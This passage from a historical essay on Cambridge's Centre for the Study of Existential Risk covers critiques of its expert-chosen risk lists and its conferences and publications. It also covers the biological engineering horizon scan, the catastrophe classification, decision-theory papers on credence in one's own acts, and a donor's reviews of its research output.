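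Evans accepted that this works for the cases on the list, but objected that singling out a small area reinforces the belief that all other research is harmless. He also argued that a fixed list misses new kinds of danger, and that it makes the choice of what to include look like a technical finding when it depends on judgements about what society values and whom it trusts. He wanted the process of deciding what counts as a threat to be open to public debate, even if officials then applied it in private. He thought scientists and intelligence agencies should make these judgements together, and that students should learn to consider misuse from the start of their training.

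Evans was writing about American biosecurity, but his argument also applies to the study of existential risk. CSER's researchers relied heavily on experts to decide which technologies to label an "extreme technological risk". In the November horizon scan of biological engineering, for example, invited specialists chose which developments to list. On Evans's view, such a list partly reflects who was invited, and readers may assume that anything missing from it is safe.

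CSER could reasonably reply that a centre with eight researchers cannot study everything, and that a horizon scan repeated by experts every few years is less rigid than a list written into regulations. This answers the complaint about fixed lists, but not the one about who makes the choice. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh later accepted part of that point, writing that a diversity of voices should be involved at every stage of a technology's development. CSER also kept in touch with Evans, its critic. He was a visiting fellow at Cambridge until June 2019, according to CRASSH's *Samuel Weiss Evans*, and CSER gave him a profile on its website that links to the talk.

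### The special issue of *Futures*

Adrian Currie, one of CSER's first postdocs, edited a special issue of the journal *Futures* on research into catastrophic and existential risk, published in 2018. According to the centre's announcement, *CSER Special Issue*, it contains fifteen papers, many of them first given at the conference. That total appears to include the introduction, in which Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh list fourteen other papers. Only two of the fourteen have authors from CSER's 2016 team: a classification of global catastrophic risks by Shahar Avin and colleagues, and Currie's own paper on geoengineering. The subjects of the other twelve include chemical weapons, supervolcanoes and the prosecution of people blamed for disasters.

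Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh begin their introduction with a time about 70,000 years ago when the human population may have fallen to between three and ten thousand, possibly after a volcanic eruption. Both the date and the cause are disputed. Humanity recovered, but they argue that this recovery is no longer a reason to expect humanity to survive, because people now depend on one another far more and have far more powerful technology.

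They thought researchers had concentrated too much on sudden catastrophes such as asteroid strikes, pandemics and superintelligent AI. They thought the field also needed to understand slow declines and chains of smaller failures, and to learn from the older research communities that study disasters and individual risks. And it had to move from studying risks to reducing them, which meant learning to work with policymakers, technology companies and the public. They wanted existential risk to become a standard consideration in assessing any new technology or government institution.

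The point about slow declines came largely from researchers outside CSER. Liu, Lauta and Maas wrote about "boring apocalypses", in which civilisation collapses gradually through several connected problems, without any spectacular event. Their typology covers vulnerabilities, the weaknesses that let a shock do lasting damage, and exposures, the ways people come to be in its path. Governments can often reduce both even when they cannot prevent the shock. Research on mass extinctions offers some support for the idea, as it suggests that communities of species had lost resilience before an asteroid or volcanic eruption wiped them out. Kareiva and Carranza reached a similar conclusion about ecosystems. They worried most about how little ecologists know about how separate stresses can amplify one another.

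Aicardi and colleagues, who worked on the ethics of the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme, were more critical. They thought speculation about general AI was "somewhat premature" and drew attention away from the social and ethical problems of the specialised systems already spreading. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that attention to one kind of risk need not come at the expense of another, and that work on near-term problems can help prevent later ones. The second point is stronger than the first, because funding and researchers' time are limited, as CSER knew from its first three years.

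### The later conferences

CSER has organised the conference every two years since. The 2018 meeting built on the recommendations of the first and was also part of the Templeton project. The theme in 2020 was Martin Rees's 2003 book, *Our Final Century*, and how the field had developed since its publication. Rees gave the keynote, and the other speakers included Lindley Johnson of NASA. The fourth conference, from 19 to 21 April 2022, covered future risks, lessons from real catastrophes, and effective global responses. CSER also presented the results of its multi-year research project, A Science of Global Risk, at the conference.

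The fifth conference took place on 17 and 18 September 2024 and sold out, according to CSER's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2024*. Mami Mizutori, formerly the United Nations' head of disaster risk reduction, gave a keynote called "Are we doing a better job to stay safe and alive?" The programme also lists Catherine Rhodes, another researcher on the 2016 team, as a member of a panel on the field's recent history. The organisers arranged the main sessions around subjects that cut across hazards, such as how local shocks spread through connected systems, and no longer gave each kind of hazard its own day. The introduction to the special issue had recommended a similar approach.

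CSER scheduled the sixth conference, focused on governance, for 17 and 18 September 2026 at Magdalene College. Tickets cost £120, or £60 for students, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk (CCCR), 17-18 September 2026*. The call for posters, published by C2D3 as *CSER's Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk*, again divided the subject largely by hazard, into climate, AI and other emerging technologies, geopolitics and nuclear weapons, and pandemics.

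## What the first researchers published, and the dispute over output

In August 2016 Ó hÉigeartaigh listed ten research projects in the *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update*. Their papers were due "online shortly", according to the heading, but most took between one and three years to appear.

He counted only one paper as already published. It came from Wintle and Sutherland's project on horizon scanning and combining experts' judgements, but he did not give its title. Two papers on the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's list of outputs from its first Templeton project could be the one he meant. "A Horizon Scan of Global Conservation Issues for 2016" is more likely, because Wintle and Sutherland both co-wrote it. Wintle also co-wrote the other, on a method of consulting experts called "Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate", but Sutherland did not.

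The later papers match the other plans roughly as follows:

- Framework for global catastrophic risks (Avin): a classification that the journal *Futures* accepted in February 2018.
- Decision theory and AI (Liu and Price): two papers on deliberation, from 2018 and 2019. A paper already under review at the journal *Synthese* in August 2016 was probably one that Liu wrote with Haim Gaifman, which came out in 2017.
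- Horizon scanning (Wintle and Sutherland): a scan of biological engineering, November 2017.
- Biotechnology governance (Rhodes): papers on international risk management and on scientific freedom in biosecurity, both 2018.
- Population ethics (Beard and Dasgupta): probably Beard's paper on luck and fairness between generations, 2019.
- The culture of science (Currie and Price): Currie's paper on creativity in existential risk research, 2018.
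- Disaster law (Weitzdörfer): a comparison of how China and Japan protect disaster victims, 2018.
- Milestones in AI: probably a paper on neglected aspects of AI progress, 2018, with Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh among its authors.

The projects on responsible technology and climate risk indicators are harder to match to publications, but two subjects that were only planned for the coming year led to well-known work. Amano, the environmental risk researcher, led a study of the world's waterbirds that *Nature* published in December 2017. Its main result was that successful conservation depends on effective governance.

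CSER had also listed the overlap between AI and cybersecurity as a possible subject. A workshop with FHI led to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report by Miles Brundage, Avin and many others on security threats from AI. It recommended more caution in publishing AI research. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a case study for the 2021 national assessment of research, links that recommendation to OpenAI's decision in early 2019 to delay publishing some of its results. The case study also summarises Currie's argument that research on existential risk needs a particular kind of creativity, and that the incentives in most traditional sciences are poorly suited to it.

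### Twenty issues in biological engineering

CSER and FHI's November 2016 workshop was one stage of a longer procedure, which *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) describes in detail. Twenty-seven people with expertise in research, industry, security and policy each proposed two to five developments that might substantially affect society. The organisers gave them an example of how broad a proposal should be. Research that could be used for good or harm was too broad, a single symposium about it was too narrow, and changes in the regulation of experiments that make microbes more dangerous were about right.

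After the organisers merged duplicates, 70 issues remained. Participants scored each one from 1 to 1,000 without seeing who had proposed it. They considered how plausible and new each issue was, and how much it might affect society over about 20 years. They also marked the issues they had already heard of.

Some people score generously and others harshly, so the organisers converted each score into a Z score, the number of standard deviations above or below that person's own average. Suppose a harsh scorer averages 500 with a standard deviation of 100, and a generous one averages 800 with a standard deviation of 50. A 700 from the harsh scorer gives a Z score of 2, but an 850 from the generous scorer gives only 1.

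The organisers ranked the issues by average Z score, let participants keep any they wanted to discuss further, and took 34 to the workshop. Each participant looked into three or four beforehand, generally outside their own field, so every discussion could include people who had checked the evidence but had no stake in the proposal. Participants then scored the issues again in private, and the top 20 went forward with two changes. One issue was an example of another, so the issue in 21st place replaced it. The group also voted to replace brain–machine interfaces, which it considered outside biological engineering.

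One of the final twenty was the security of automated laboratories, where robots turn digital files into DNA with less and less human oversight. An attacker who altered a sequence in a database might cause researchers to make a harmful organism without knowing it. DNA could also carry an attack on a computer. Researchers at the University of Washington built a DNA sequence that exploited a flaw in sequencing software, although they had added the flaw themselves.

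Another was the practice of regulating dangerous microbes by name. A virus made from parts of the measles, rinderpest and canine distemper viruses has no obvious place on a list of species. Most strains of the bacterium *Bacillus cereus* are harmless, but after scientists identified toxic ones, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had to rewrite its rules. Wintle and colleagues wanted such lists to describe what an organism can do as well as what it is. Sam Weiss Evans made a similar complaint about fixed lists at CSER's conference a month after the workshop.

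The participants did not agree closely. In the first round, Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.15, and the median correlation between two people's rankings was 0.11. Wintle and colleagues call the agreement substantial, but their statistical test shows only that it was very unlikely to be due to chance. A different group might well have chosen a different twenty, especially as everyone in this group worked in the UK or the US.

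Because participants were looking for novel issues, they also excluded some of the gravest dangers. They considered the risk from a small, malicious group with growing resources too well known to include. CSER's Templeton project had started from a very similar concern. The list is therefore most useful for checking what specialists might be overlooking, and Wintle and colleagues warn against reading it as a list of the most important issues. They suggested repeating the scan about every two years, and Kemp, Adam and colleagues published the next one, *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, in May 2020.

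### A classification of catastrophes

The horizon scan examined developments one at a time, whereas Avin, Wintle and colleagues, in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, looked for what different catastrophes have in common. They divided each catastrophe into the critical system that fails, how the harm spreads around the world, and the failures of prevention or response that allow it to happen. A system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Examples range from the cells and organs of the body to food supply and health care.

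One of their examples is a pandemic that starts with an accidental release from a laboratory. The critical systems it affects include the human body. The microbe copies itself and spreads through air, water and international travel. Prevention can fail at several levels. A technician may lack skill or underestimate the danger, the laboratory may have too few staff or the wrong incentives, and outside authorities may fail to monitor it or enforce the rules. A pandemic that began because governments had spent too little on monitoring animal diseases might harm the same systems and spread in the same ways, but preventing it would require different measures.

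The classification is most useful for comparing risks. An asteroid strike, a supervolcanic eruption and a nuclear war have different causes, but each could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. Someone worried only about nuclear war would probably concentrate on disarmament, while considering all three might lead them to also invest in ways to produce food without sunlight, which would help after any of them.

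Avin and colleagues used the method to compare eight scenarios, but only by the systems affected and the ways harm spreads. They left out failures of prevention because including them would have split every scenario into many smaller ones. This is a serious gap for a centre that wanted to reduce risks, since policy can do most through prevention. The classification also contains no probabilities, and a measure that helps against three very unlikely disasters may be worth less than one that helps against a single likely one. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that probability, cost and effectiveness need separate analysis.

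They hoped that experts would keep the classification up to date through a shared repository. CSER researchers, including Avin, later built a related "living bibliography" of research on existential and global catastrophic risk, which uses crowdsourcing and machine learning. According to the introductory note to a reprint (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2024), the original paper provided a framework for much of CSER's research.

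### Can people bet on their own choices?

Liu and Price worked on the more abstract question of whether a person can be, say, 70 per cent confident that she will do something while she is still deciding whether to do it. They argue in *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019) that in one important sense she cannot. On their view, while she deliberates about an act, she has no credence, or degree of belief, that she will perform it. The title comes from DARC, which stands for "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences", an acronym by the philosopher Alan Hájek, who rejects the idea.

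Hájek objected that such gaps in belief would cause trouble for the theory of probability. Liu and Price reply that gaps are common, because changing one's mind takes time. In their example, Miss Marple is 75 per cent sure before lunch that the butler did it. She learns something new over lunch and spends the afternoon pacing the garden. It would be misleading to say she is still 75 per cent sure, but she has not yet reached a new figure.

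They also have a deeper argument, based on what philosophers call transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you think about the weather, not about your own mind. Likewise, if the owner of a guest house asks whether you will have toast, you think about whether to have it. If she then asks whether you expect to order toast today, you can only consider the original question again and choose, even though you could predict another guest's order from his habits.

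Hájek thought that people should know more than onlookers about their own future acts, because they have access to their own intentions. Liu and Price agree that people have this special knowledge, but say that people get it by deciding what to do, without relying on evidence about what they are likely to do.

The usual way to measure a credence is with a bet, an approach the philosopher Frank Ramsey developed in 1926. If you would pay up to £7 for a ticket that pays £10 when it rains, your credence in rain is 70 per cent. A companion paper, Liu and Price (2019), *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explains why this method does not work for an act you are still deciding on.

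Suppose you would rather stay at home than go to a lecture, and the difference is worth £3 to you. Someone offers you a betting ticket that pays £10 if you go. If you buy it for £6 and go, you make £4 on the ticket and lose £3 by going out, so you are £1 better off. You would buy the ticket at any price below £7.

This price is just the £10 prize minus the £3 that going costs you, but by Ramsey's method it would mean that you were 70 per cent confident of going. If the prize were £20, you would pay up to £17, and your supposed credence would jump to 85 per cent. A real 70 per cent credence in rain would make a £20 ticket worth £14, which is still 70 per cent of the prize, because a bet on rain doesn't affect the weather, whereas the lecture ticket gives you a reason to go.

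The paper's first critics included Larks, the pseudonym of a donor who reviews AI safety organisations each year on the Effective Altruism Forum. Larks read a draft in 2017 and was unconvinced, writing that even a woman who is still deciding whether she is 50 or 75 per cent confident would presumably choose a side if she had to bet, and that there must be some odds at which she would switch. The companion paper, *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, which CSER's page dates to 17 September 2018, contains an answer, although it does not mention Larks. If the bet is on her own act, the odds at which she switches reveal what she prefers.

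This may show only that betting is a poor way to measure a credence, as the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz had pointed out, so it does not prove that she has none. Liu and Price accept his point and argue that much of the dispute is about what to call a credence. Larks's objection is also stronger in the case of Miss Marple. A bet on the butler does not change who committed the murder, so if she had to bet while pacing the garden, her choice would reveal something very like a belief.

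Larks also doubted that the work was directly related to AI safety. CSER had listed it under "Decision Theory and AI", but none of the three main conclusions of *Heart of DARCness* is about AI.

### Larks's reviews and CSER's replies

Larks's first review, in December 2016, compared what each organisation had published on AI that year with its budget. Larks gave little weight to conferences and public outreach because they were too hard to evaluate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a mathematical research group in California, had published several papers on a budget of about $1.75 million. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a much smaller American group, had produced work on AI strategy on about $170,000.

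CSER's website showed no published research. Larks found this disappointing after several years and encouraged the centre to publish work before peer review finished. CSER had told Larks that papers were under review but that it could not yet share them publicly. It also could not comment on a draft of Larks's review because of its December conference.

Larks gave CSER considerable credit for the £10 million grant that created CFI, and thought the grant was a good return on CSER's money to the extent that CSER was responsible for it. But Larks doubted that one city could support many such centres, and thought CFI might struggle to hire if CSER had.

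Ó hÉigeartaigh replied a year later, in a comment on Larks's next review. He wrote that the first researcher had arrived in autumn 2015, so by December 2016 CSER had been doing research for one year, not several. Before that it had only him, part-time. He said the new researchers were starting from scratch on the subject, and that getting work through peer review within a year would have been difficult. After Larks's 2018 review, he added that most of the postdocs had started in mid-2016, and that setting up CFI had taken much of the leadership's time in 2016 and 2017, especially his own.

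The dates support his main point. According to the University of Cambridge, Beard started in April 2016 and Currie in June, so they had been at the centre for about eight and six months when Larks reviewed it. The bioengineering workshop had taken place only the month before. It was unreasonable to count the years from 2012 to 2015 as research time.

Peer review explains only part of the delay. Avin started in September 2015, but *Futures* received the classification paper only on 26 May 2017, and accepted it less than nine months later. Unless another journal had rejected it, the paper was still unfinished when Larks wrote. Larks's advice to publish early was also practical, since a draft of *Heart of DARCness* was online by December 2017, before the journal published it. CSER could at least have put its one published paper on the website.

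By the 2017 review, CSER had a web page for its research. Larks considered Liu's work on the foundations of decision theory valuable for AI safety, but found it strange that two of his papers did not mention CSER. Larks also noted that CSER had presented to the House of Lords and employed several native Mandarin speakers, who might help it work with Chinese researchers. Larks put the centre's annual budget at about £750,000, with just under half going to AI, and again donated to other organisations.

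That review did not mention the bioengineering scan, which had come out the month before. In 2018 Larks observed that CSER had published more than in previous years, and Ó hÉigeartaigh responded with a list of fourteen further publications. Most were on subjects other than AI, such as biodiversity and disaster law, so a review of AI research could cover only part of CSER's work. The list also overstates the centre's output, because nine of the fourteen had lead authors from outside CSER.

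### Money and influence after 2016

In August 2016 Ó hÉigeartaigh said CSER's first funding would run out in September 2018, but Larks wrote in December 2017 that the grants would last until 2019. Larks had shown CSER a draft, so the later date may reflect an extension or new money.

The next large Templeton grant began in December 2019, fourteen months after the first was due to end. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* gives its value as $1,606,435 over three years. That was about £1.2 million at the time, a third less than the first grant. Rees directed the new project, which aimed to model how global risks affect one another and to develop practical policies for managing them. The foundation now described "Managing Extreme Technological Risk", which had funded much of the first team, as a pilot.

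By then CSER had more influence in Parliament. It provided the secretariat for the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations in the group's first year, and its researchers advised on a Future Generations Bill that Lord Bird, the group's co-chair, was promoting. According to the University of Cambridge, Bird said the draft bill would not exist without the centre's work. The university was trying to demonstrate its influence to assessors, but Bird's statement is better evidence than the university's own opinion.

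In 2023 the university launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which brought CSER together with CFI and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. According to CSER, the institute supports teaching as well as research. The first students on its new master's course in the field arrived in October 2025, ten years after CSER's first postdocs.
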